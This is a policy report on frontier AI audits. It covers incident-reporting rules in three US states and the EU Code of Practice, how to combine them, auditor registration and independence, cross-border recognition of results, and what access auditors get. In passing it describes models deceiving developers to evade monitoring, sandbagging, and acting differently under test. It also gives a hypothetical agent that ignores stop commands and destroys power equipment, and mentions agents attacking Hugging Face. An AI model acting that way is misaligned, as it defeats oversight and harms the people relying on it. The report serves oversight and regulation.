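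Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, want any software that checks compliance automatically to identify each faulty item and the provision it violates, rather than give a single aggregate score. For example, it might report that a particular dataset has too many errors under Article 10 of the EU AI Act. With only a score, whoever has to fix the problem must repeat the inspection. Marino and Lane also consider false findings of compliance especially harmful because the fault goes unrepaired. Both arguments apply equally to human auditors.

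A sensible safeguard is to designate some criteria as decisive before the audit begins. A developer that failed any of them could not receive a favourable overall finding for that jurisdiction, however high its coverage percentage. The auditor could still publish that percentage, but would list every failure next to it.

### One incident under four sets of rules

The three American states have copied much of their wording from one another, so their incident rules should be among the easiest to combine. The table compares these rules with the EU Code of Practice, using the Illinois statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the text of California's section 22757.13 from Counsel Stack, a legal database.

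| | Illinois | New York | California | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Any frontier developer | Signatories with systemic-risk models |
| What they report | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| When the clock starts | On learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | On determining that an incident occurred, or on learning such facts | On discovering the incident | On becoming aware |
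| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
| Later reports | Optional amendment | Optional amendment | Optional amendment | Updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |

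The three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of learning that such an incident has put someone in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. This is in addition to the ordinary report, which goes to a different office.

The Illinois statute does not postpone incident reporting until 1 January 2028, although Cooley gives that as the effective date for the whole law. A cautious developer should be ready to report from 1 January 2027.

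Illinois and New York recognise four kinds of critical safety incident, and California's SB 53 uses the same four:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

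Morrison Foerster confirms that California and New York also define catastrophic risk the same way. The definition covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Under the Code, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm it causes. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers must report a death to the AI Office within 10 days, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within 15. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that for infrastructure, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough to require a report.

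These definitions diverge most when nobody is hurt:

| Event | Three American states | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights; no one is injured | No report required | Report within 5 days |
| A model deceives its developer's monitoring system, showing a materially higher catastrophic risk, but causes no harm | Report within 72 hours (15 days in California) | Probably no report unless there was also a serious cybersecurity breach |
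| A model destroys power equipment worth $40 million; no one is injured | Probably no report | Report within 2 days |
| A developer loses control of a model and one person dies | Report within 72 hours (15 days in California) | Report within 10 days, or sooner if another category applies |

Suppose an electricity company in Europe uses an AI agent built on a frontier model. The model's developer has signed the Code and also offers the model in all three states. At 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, the developer learns that the agent has ignored commands to stop and destroyed several transformers, cutting off power to a region. The damage comes to $40 million, and there are no known injuries. The Code requires a report by Wednesday, and the developer sends one to the AI Office on Tuesday, within the shortest deadline that applies so far.

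At 15:00 on Wednesday, the electricity company tells the developer that the power cut killed a man who depended on a ventilator at home. The event now appears to be a loss of control that caused a death. None of the state laws limits the duty to harm within the state, so a death in Europe can trigger all three. The developer must report to Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general and to New York's office by 15:00 on Saturday 6 March, and to California's office by 18 March. If the power is still off on Wednesday and other patients are in imminent danger, the 24-hour rule also requires the developer to disclose the incident to an appropriate authority by 15:00 on Thursday.

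Tuesday's report to the AI Office satisfies none of these duties. Illinois and New York both specify that their requirements apply in addition to those of other laws, and the three states' clauses on equivalent federal rules don't cover European rules. Sending the Tuesday report to every office would have helped, but the event probably wasn't a critical safety incident at that point, so the developer could not have explained in the report why it was one. The developer would still have needed to add the death and that explanation.

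The starting point can also be unclear. If the developer's lawyers don't formally decide until Friday afternoon that the death counts, New York's "determination" clock would run until Monday 8 March. But New York also starts a clock when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief, and the statute doesn't specify which clock applies. An auditor should use the earlier starting point, which is also the only one that satisfies Illinois law.

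In the EU, the developer should add the death to its report by 13 March to be safe. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must also describe the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and the root cause. The first four-weekly update would be due by 30 March. If the developer resolved the incident on 30 April, its final report would be due by 29 June. The states require much less, mainly the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies.

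### Three ways to combine the rules

One design applies the strictest rule everywhere. This works well for requirements that differ only in degree, such as how often a developer must review its framework. For incidents, the developer would have to report every event covered by any of the laws to all five offices, by the shortest deadline and in as much detail as the EU requires. Staff would spend the first days of a crisis writing to regulators that don't require a report, often before anyone knew the cause.

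Overreporting could also expose confidential information. The state laws exempt reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests. If a developer told Illinois about stolen weights when nobody had been hurt, the incident would fall outside the statutory definition, so the exemption might not apply.

A common core with national modules avoids most of these problems. The core covers work that every law depends on, such as detecting incidents, recording when staff learned of them and preserving the evidence. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission wants providers to track such information continuously because much of it may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time they become aware of an incident. Each module then adds one jurisdiction's definitions, deadlines and report recipients. When California changes its deadline,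 only the California module has to be updated. But someone has to maintain every module, and an auditor may need local lawyers to interpret some of them.

A third design uses an international standard as the reference and compares each law with it. Comparing n laws with a standard takes n comparisons, while comparing them with one another takes n(n − 1)/2, so nine laws need nine comparisons instead of 36. But two laws can each partly match the standard without matching each other. If a standard requires a plan for handling incidents, one law might match only the part about informing customers and another only the part about informing regulators. Both would appear next to the same clause of the standard even though their requirements do not overlap.

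For frontier developers, the common core is the best of the three approaches, and a standard can supply its wording. The strictest rule can still settle individual entries where the requirements differ only in degree.

### What the existing standards can supply

ISO/IEC 42001 is the most obvious source for the core. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including risk assessment, internal audits and corrective action. One of its controls calls for a documented plan for communicating incidents to users. This control is a useful starting point for a shared criterion, but it sets no 72-hour deadline and does not mention the Illinois attorney general. Certification would therefore support the core without proving compliance with any of the modules. ISO/IEC 42006 covers the competence of the bodies that issue the certificates.

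European harmonised standards could carry more legal weight. The European Commission requests them, and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Code of Practice provides less certainty. Under its objectives, as reproduced by Zacherl (2025) in *Code of Practice*, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

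CEN and CENELEC are behind schedule. prEN 18286, a draft on quality management, was the first of their AI Act standards to reach public consultation, in October 2025. At that point they aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. In May 2026, Brown still described the European work on technical claims about AI systems as under development. At the end of 2026, an auditor should treat any of these standards as a draft, useful for wording but without legal effect, unless its reference appears in the Official Journal. The standards mainly cover high-risk systems, so frontier developers will probably depend on the Code for longer.

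In October 2023, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a crosswalk, a table that matches Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. AI Verify combines questions about a company's processes with technical tests of properties such as fairness and robustness, while NIST organises its guidance under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company that has gathered evidence for one framework can look up where it fits in the other. The crosswalk shows that two governments with different approaches can agree on such a table. But both frameworks are voluntary, so the agencies did not have to reconcile binding deadlines, legal definitions or penalties.

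A common objection to relying on standards is that certification covers management processes and provides little information about the model. Brown, whose firm BABL AI audits algorithms, agrees that this applies to ISO/IEC 42001. He writes that an organisation can have excellent documentation and still deploy a hiring model with biased results. He proposes certification for the organisation and separate assurance work, under ISAE 3000, for claims about the system's behaviour.

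Brown cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission based its audit method on ISAE 3000, and according to Brown, the framework worked. Auditors could assess procedures, such as whether a platform had documented its systems. But they had few established criteria for how the algorithms should behave, so each firm developed its own. Brown's firm sells this kind of work and lobbied for the Commission's approach. He therefore has an interest in defending the framework, which makes his admission that it lacked technical criteria more persuasive.

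The objection is right about what a certificate proves, but that doesn't justify leaving standards out of a crosswalk. Much of what the frontier AI laws require is conduct by the company, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident on time, and process criteria suit those duties. Questions about the model need criteria with a measurable result. One such criterion might require that a model's safeguards let through usable answers to fewer than 2% of a defined class of weapons questions, with 95% confidence. A model that gave no usable answers in 300 independent trials would pass, since the upper confidence limit is about 1%. A model that gave three would fail, because the limit rises to about 2.6% even though the observed rate is 1%.

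None of the four sets of rules in the incident example specifies a threshold like the 2%, so an auditor who picks one is making policy as well as checking compliance. Virginia's legislature has asked a state commission to examine whether measurable metrics for AI risk exist, as part of a study of independent verification due by 1 November 2026. Until regulators adopt common thresholds, a crosswalk should show who set each one, so that a foreign regulator can accept the measurements and still apply its own limit.

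## Who may audit and when another country accepts the result

Shared criteria save little work if a regulator abroad does not trust the auditor who applied them. Governments have begun to write rules on who is competent and independent enough to audit AI developers, but none appears to have agreed to accept another country's audit of a frontier developer.

### Registration and designation in California

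On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors. AB 1405 requires anyone who conducts a "covered" AI audit to register. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of independent verification organisations, which the state designates after they demonstrate their expertise. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq.

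From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. Applicants must tell the state's Government Operations Agency which California laws they audit against, what certifications they hold and which published standards they follow. Registered auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. Mondaq does not mention a test of applicants' skill, so a registration number probably shows only that the auditor has filed the required information and accepted the rules.

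The rules on independence are more demanding. An auditor must refuse the work if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the developer for the subject of the audit. An engineer who ran a developer's biological tests until March 2029 could not audit them that November, but the 12-month rule would no longer apply to her in April 2030.

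AB 1405 also requires the audit report to include its scope, results, limitations and remedies for any deficiencies. A foreign regulator would find the limitations especially useful, since they show what the auditor did not examine. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting rules, but their licence is no evidence that they can test a model for hacking skills.

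SB 813 addresses competence more directly by requiring a verification organisation to show that it can assess AI risks and identify suitable metrics and methods. After designation, the organisation reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and any funding that could affect its independence.

The agency must also let organisations reuse audits and assessments prepared for "substantially similar requirements". Mondaq cautions that reuse is not automatic and requires an analysis of the gaps. An Illinois audit report from 2028 could presumably cover the overlapping parts of a California verification. The summary gives standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 as examples and does not discuss foreign laws, so whether a European evaluation can be reused will depend on the criteria the agency writes.

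Those criteria are due sooner than the legislature planned. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, requires the agency to publish them by 1 May 2027 and set up the registry of auditors by 1 December 2027. (Mondaq gives both dates for the registry, but the order supports the later one.) Auditors will therefore have 13 months to register before the ban on unregistered audits begins.

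The order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws. After consulting four outside experts, the agency published them on 16 November in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Under the main proposal, the state would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or technical competence (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

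The legislature would have to pass all of this. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported on 2 December that Newsom intended to issue another order the following week, so that agencies could prepare for bills not yet passed. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put independent verification into law. For now, a foreign regulator that wants to rely on a California auditor has only the September laws as guidance, and the agency has not yet published the criteria for designation.

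### European evaluators and accredited certifiers

The EU's Code of Practice excuses a developer from external testing if an early search finds no qualified evaluator, so the EU needs to define who qualifies. A very strict definition could reduce external testing, because fewer organisations would meet it and more developers could claim the exemption. A loose definition would let developers count weak tests as external testing.

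The AI Office has proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented the idea to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the workshop on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* states that evaluators should know the relevant field, have evaluation skills, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Workshop participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The Office describes the report as its current view, which may change.

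How the scores are combined can determine which evaluators qualify. Suppose one evaluator scores 9 out of 10 for qualifications and 3 for independence, while another scores 6 for both. Their averages are the same, but the first may be too close to the developer for anyone to rely on its results. A minimum score on each criterion would prevent strong qualifications from making up for a conflict of interest.

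ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies only to organisations that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management system certifiers, which forbids them to advise a client on the system they certify. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for auditors' knowledge of AI and the length of audits. Tests of the model itself need a competent laboratory, and the usual standard for laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. Under that standard, laboratories are expected to use suitable methods, validate any they develop themselves and evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements. Many evaluators of frontier models would probably struggle to validate their methods.

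### Who pays the evaluators

The organisations that evaluate frontier models are much smaller than the developers. CNBC reported in October 2026 that METR, one of the best-known non-profit evaluators, had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its funding had grown from $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 to about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry tasks, had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 in a year and raised $40 million. Larger firms such as Accenture also do this work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for evaluators it is bringing into the company, but would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term.

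Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member who backed both auditor laws, has heard evaluators admit that they have to be careful because they want developers to give them access again. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares evaluators to the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

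As a remedy, Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool. If one developer pays $4 million of an evaluator's $10 million annual budget, a harsh report could cost the evaluator 40% of its income. With pooled funding, the developer could not cut that budget in retaliation, but it could still refuse to show the evaluator its next model.

METR's experience suggests this second kind of pressure is real. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its report on how the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yet according to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that developers keep working with them.

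Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could make other staff more cautious.

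More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter about access and money. They want developers to use several evaluation groups, give each the same access as the company's own safety staff, and leave editorial control with the evaluators. California's report goes further and recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to developers. This would be the most complete remedy if the law also guaranteed access, because the developer would control neither the auditor's fee nor whether the auditor was invited back. The state would need officials who can tell good evaluators from bad ones, and there are few good evaluators to assign.

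The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public computing project, so the surcharge would not increase auditors' independence, and it would make thorough audits slightly more expensive.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology objects to compulsory assessments for a different reason. He argues that companies assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. He is probably right about some companies, but even a reluctant company's audit would produce information that regulators would otherwise lack.

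### How a result reaches a foreign regulator

Many industries already have a way to move test results across borders. Suppose a laboratory in Norway tests an American model for hacking skills, and the developer wants a regulator in Singapore to use the results. In established fields, four steps would connect them:

1. The laboratory shows Norway's national accreditation body that it is competent to carry out that particular test, normally under ISO/IEC 17025.
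2. Accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate the Norwegian body, using a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011.
3. Bodies that pass join an international arrangement and treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. Two global networks used to run these arrangements, and at the start of 2026 they merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.
4. The regulator in Singapore accepts the laboratory's result under its own law.

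For frontier models, acceptance by another country can fail at the first step, accreditation. Accreditation covers a defined scope, so a laboratory accredited to check the security of payment cards could not use that accreditation for tests of an AI model's hacking skills. To accredit a laboratory for those tests, the accreditation body would need an agreed method, and the evaluators of frontier models don't yet have one.

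The international arrangement in the third step is an agreement between accreditation bodies, and governments can ignore it. From 2029, for example, an accredited Norwegian firm would have to register in California before selling a covered audit there.

Governments can remove such obstacles by treaty. Article 39 of the EU AI Act lets an assessment body from outside the EU do the work of a notified body if its home country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets equivalent requirements. But notified bodies have no role in supervising frontier models, so these agreements would not make one country's frontier audits acceptable in another.

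### One audit for five medical device regulators

Medical devices offer the closest precedent for a shared audit of a company. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which became fully operational in 2017, a manufacturer has one audit that regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can all use. The audit covers ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for medical devices, and the additional requirements of each participating country where the manufacturer sells. This report recommended the same design earlier for frontier AI, with a common core and national modules.

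The audits run in a three-year cycle, with a full audit in the first year and a smaller one in each of the next two. Auditors grade each failure on a common scale from 1 to 5, so a regulator in Brasília can see how serious a problem is without knowing the conventions of the Canadian firm that found it. A first failure in a process that directly affects the device, such as design, starts at grade 3. It rises to 4 if the auditors found the same failure in a recent audit, and to 5 if the manufacturer also released defective devices as a result. When a failure reaches grade 5, the auditors must alert the regulators within five working days.

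Frontier AI auditing has no comparable grading scale, so a European reader could not easily tell whether a "material deviation" in an Illinois report would count as a grade 2 or a grade 5.

The manufacturer chooses and pays the auditing organisation, an arrangement that critics object to in AI evaluation. To compensate, the regulators assess the organisations' offices, observe some of their audits and can withdraw their recognition, so an auditor that is too lenient with one client risks losing all its clients. California's proposed licences could have a similar effect, provided that the state observes audits as well as reading the annual reports.

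Each regulator still makes its own decision. The US Food and Drug Administration generally uses the reports in place of its routine inspections but can still inspect a factory when it suspects a problem. Canada relies on the programme most, requiring a certificate from it for all but the lowest-risk class of devices. The programme probably works partly because the five countries did not have to agree on which devices to approve.

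### Shared safety data for chemicals

Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) made a more limited agreement in 1981. When they assess a chemical, they must accept test data from a laboratory in another member country if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice. The system later opened to non-members, including India, Brazil and Singapore.

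The laboratory principles respond to a fraud discovered in the 1970s, when American officials found that Industrial Bio-Test, a large commercial laboratory, had falsified safety studies for its clients. A regulator who received one of those studies could not easily tell that it was false, a problem AI auditors would recognise. The principles therefore require a study plan, preserved raw data and a quality assurance unit independent of the people conducting the study. National authorities inspect the laboratories and audit individual studies, and inspectors from other member countries periodically evaluate those authorities.

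Each country still decides what the data mean. Suppose a rat study in India finds that a pesticide causes liver damage above 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Two regulators must accept the study, but one may apply a safety factor of 100 and allow people an intake of 0.1 milligrams, while the other applies a factor of 1,000 and allows 0.01. The manufacturer avoids a second study even though the limits differ tenfold. The OECD has estimated that the system saves governments and companies about €309 million a year.

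A similar agreement for AI would cover evaluation results and leave each regulator to decide whether a developer complies. This is easier to negotiate than recognition of whole audits, because countries would not have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. They would still need written test guidelines. Publishing the OECD's methods does not change how a pesticide affects a rat, but if evaluators publish their AI test questions, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and regulators will learn less from the next model's score. An AI agreement would therefore need a public procedure and at least some secret questions that the participating authorities could inspect.

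### American inspectors and Chinese audit firms

The third precedent is a dispute between the United States and China over whether a foreign authority may inspect a country's auditors. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, US law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including firms based abroad. China refused to allow full inspections for more than a decade, citing its sovereignty and the protection of state secrets. A 2013 memorandum let the PCAOB request documents for investigations but did not open the firms to regular inspection.

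Congress toughened the consequences of refusing inspections in December 2020, months after the Chinese coffee chain Luckin admitted fabricating sales. A new act would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three consecutive years, a period Congress later shortened to two. More than 200 companies faced a possible ban.

The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB said it could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete, unredacted working papers, and interview everyone involved. China's securities regulator stressed that the PCAOB would obtain the papers through the Chinese side, which would also take part in the interviews. The wording was consistent with both accounts, so the PCAOB's actual access depended on how the agreement was carried out.

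More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn and examined eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December the PCAOB announced that it had received full access. In May 2023 it reported that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in seven of the eight audits. It noted that deficiency rates are often high when it first inspects firms in a country. Even so, investors had relied on such opinions for years while the PCAOB could not check them.

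This was an agreement about access, and the United States never agreed to rely on Chinese supervision, so this kind of agreement is a fallback for countries that do not trust each other's authorities. It also depended on pressure that few regulators can apply. The EU can restrict a frontier model that breaks its rules, but it has no law that removes a model from the market because European officials cannot inspect the developer's auditor. If a smaller country threatened to remove a model for that reason, the developer might withdraw.

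### What AI has and lacks

| Condition | Medical devices | Chemicals | Audit firms in China | Frontier AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed method | ISO 13485, national additions and common grades | OECD test guidelines and laboratory principles | PCAOB inspected against US standards | Standards for management; no common method for auditing a developer or grading failures |
| Supervision of auditors or laboratories | Regulators assess and observe auditing organisations | National authorities inspect laboratories; foreign inspectors evaluate the authorities | PCAOB inspected the firms itself | California's criteria due in May 2027; EU scoring system still a proposal |
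| Legal basis for using the result | Each regulator's own law | Binding OECD decision | US law; no mutual recognition | No agreement between countries; limited reuse clause in California |
| Access to the evidence | Full reports go to regulators | Authorities can inspect raw data | Complete working papers and interviews | Depends on national law and contracts |
| Pressure to take part | Canadian licences require a certificate | Repeating the studies is expensive | Threat of a trading ban | EU can restrict models, but no country requires a portable audit |

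The most urgent gap is the lack of a test method. Governments could sign a treaty next year to recognise each other's audits, but without a method they would not know what they were agreeing to accept. Supervision of auditors should come next. It need not wait for perfect test methods, because a regulator can already check whether an auditor kept its raw data and disclosed its income.

### What governments have promised

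Twenty states and the President of the European Commission backed a call led by Finland and Norway in September 2026. The list stayed open, and Jefferson Public Radio later put the support at nearly 30 countries, citing the Finnish foreign ministry. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026) calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for "qualified evaluators". It calls on governments to coordinate standards and give every region access to trusted evaluation, and on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. It does not define a qualified evaluator or call on any country to accept another's results.

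The Paris Declaration of 9 November is more specific, though official lists of its signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Canada described its list as still being updated, so nine is the better figure. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but only the Canadian list includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, covered the declaration.

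The wording of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) varies between published versions. The French presidency's (Élysée) and Dutch versions list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version leaves the word out. Canada may have published an earlier draft. All three versions include the commitments that matter most for recognition.

Under the declaration, policymakers, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with common technical standards and tools. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository, which could include testing protocols and results. A standard format would make one regulator's evidence much easier for another to read. The repository should leave out test questions that need to stay secret.

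The declaration also commits its signatories to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A government could cite the word "recognized" to justify accepting a foreign standard, but it is not obliged to accept one. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A developer that already chooses its own evaluators and limits their access could reasonably claim to be keeping that promise.

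Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The complaint is fair about enforcement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement specified neither a timetable nor sanctions, and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models differently. These differences need not prevent countries from recognizing audit results, as the five device regulators show, but those regulators first agreed on an audit method and a way to supervise the auditors.

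The absence of the United States is a bigger obstacle, because many frontier developers are based there. O'Shaughnessy expects that it will be very hard to create an international framework until the United States has a domestic one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would provide for independent verification organisations at the federal level. If it passed, other governments would at least know which American authority to negotiate with.

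### What the joint tests contribute

Under the Paris Declaration, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is expected to help make results comparable. Government institutes and offices from ten members, including the United States, the UK, Japan, Singapore and the European Commission, launched the network in November 2024 under an earlier name. It has run a series of joint tests to find out why institutes testing the same model might get different results.

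In the first, institutes from the United States, the UK and Singapore tested the academic knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its tendency to give unsupported answers about a supplied text, and its performance in several languages. A second exercise, reported in June 2025, tested two models in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The participants compared human and AI judgements of the answers and found enough disagreement to recommend that people keep checking the automated scores. A third, in July 2025, tested AI agents that carry out tasks over several steps. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another covered cybersecurity. The organisers were more interested in the test methods than in the scores.

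These exercises give regulators no basis yet for accepting one another's results. The participants were public institutes, most of the models were ones that anybody could download, and nobody set a passing score. But they resemble the comparisons that accreditation bodies use to check whether laboratories are competent. In such a comparison, a laboratory measures something for which the organisers already have a reference value. A common formula divides the difference between the two values by their combined uncertainty:

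Eₙ = (laboratory result − reference value) ÷ √(U² laboratory + U² reference)

Each U is the expanded uncertainty, usually about twice the standard error. A result between −1 and 1 is satisfactory.

Suppose the network's reference result, from 520 independent trials, is that a model refuses 70% of a class of dangerous requests. A new evaluator runs 250 trials and finds that it refuses 62%. The expanded uncertainties are about 4.0 and 6.1 percentage points, so Eₙ = −8 ÷ √(6.1² + 4.0²), or about −1.1. This is just outside the accepted range of −1 to 1, and chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The evaluator may have used different instructions, scored partial refusals differently or received another version of the model. Once it has found the cause, it can correct its method and try again.

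An accreditation body could require evaluators to pass several such comparisons before approving them for a particular test. Regulators could use that approval without a treaty. California's agency could count it towards designation in the criteria it must publish by 1 May 2027, and the AI Office could give credit for it when scoring evaluators. A developer could then submit the same test results to both, and each authority would still decide for itself whether the model was safe enough.

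## What auditors can see and what the law lets them take abroad

Even a competent, independent auditor can miss a violation if the developer shows them too little. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for wider access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that an auditor who sees only a model's outputs can find examples of bad behaviour but will struggle to establish how common it is, which part of the system causes it or whether a repair removed the cause. They called for white-box access and for "outside-the-box" access to the developer's code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

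Later work has mostly extended this argument. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) accepts black-box tests as a useful preliminary check but argues that evaluations for loss of control, especially for deception, need deeper access. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see governance records and how the company allocates its computing power.

### What each kind of access can answer

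With an ordinary customer account, an auditor can check what the developer has published and whether the product's safeguards work that day. If the auditor asks 200 questions about making a biological weapon and gets four usable answers, that is evidence about the safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the other 196 questions failed because the model lacks the knowledge or because a filter blocked the answers. The auditor also can't see models that only the company's staff use.

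A developer can go further and give auditors a programming interface (API) to a version of the model that has no filters and rarely refuses. If the same 200 questions now produce 130 usable answers, the model can produce the information, and the public depends on the safeguards for protection. A framework that bases its danger threshold on what the model is able to do would have to use the second figure. A low score would still be ambiguous, since the model might be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

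Fine-tuning, a short period of further training on chosen examples, can help resolve that ambiguity. If training on a few dozen answered chemistry questions raises a model's score on unrelated biology questions from 20% to 60%, the training probably drew out knowledge the model already had, because the examples contained no biology. Fine-tuning also shows how easily someone who stole the model could train away its safeguards. Because fine-tuning changes the model, the auditor learns what someone could make it do but little about how it behaves as sold.

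Auditors who have the weights can calculate which small changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a forbidden answer, and so find weaknesses they would be unlikely to reach by guessing. With access to activations, they can look for signs that the model treats a test differently from ordinary use. Neither weights nor activations show whether the company tested the model on time or ignored the result.

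Training records include the data, the rules that rewarded some answers over others, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Auditors can use them to check whether test questions leaked into the training data, whether training rewarded deception, and whether the total computation crossed a legal threshold such as 10²⁶ operations. The records are a poor guide to how the finished model will behave, because training often has unintended effects.

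An Illinois audit mostly concerns the company's conduct. Internal documents are the best evidence of that conduct, although they contain only what somebody chose to write down. Unlike the model's weights, a dated test log and a release approval can show that a biological test came before the release. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received redacted and unredacted drafts, then obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. A reviewer with both drafts can judge whether the redactions would mislead the public.

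Staff can fill some of the gaps. An engineer might mention an internal model or a near miss that the auditor didn't know to ask about. Her recollection would be weak evidence on its own, so the auditor would look for a log or message that confirms it.

Deeper access to the model is not always more useful. An auditor with the developer's documents and a customer account would know more about whether the developer followed its framework than an auditor with the weights and no documents.

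### What the European Commission can demand

The EU has some of the strongest access powers on paper. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's online text, *Article 92*, gives two grounds for an evaluation. Either the information obtained under Article 91 was insufficient to assess compliance, or the Office is investigating systemic risks, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.

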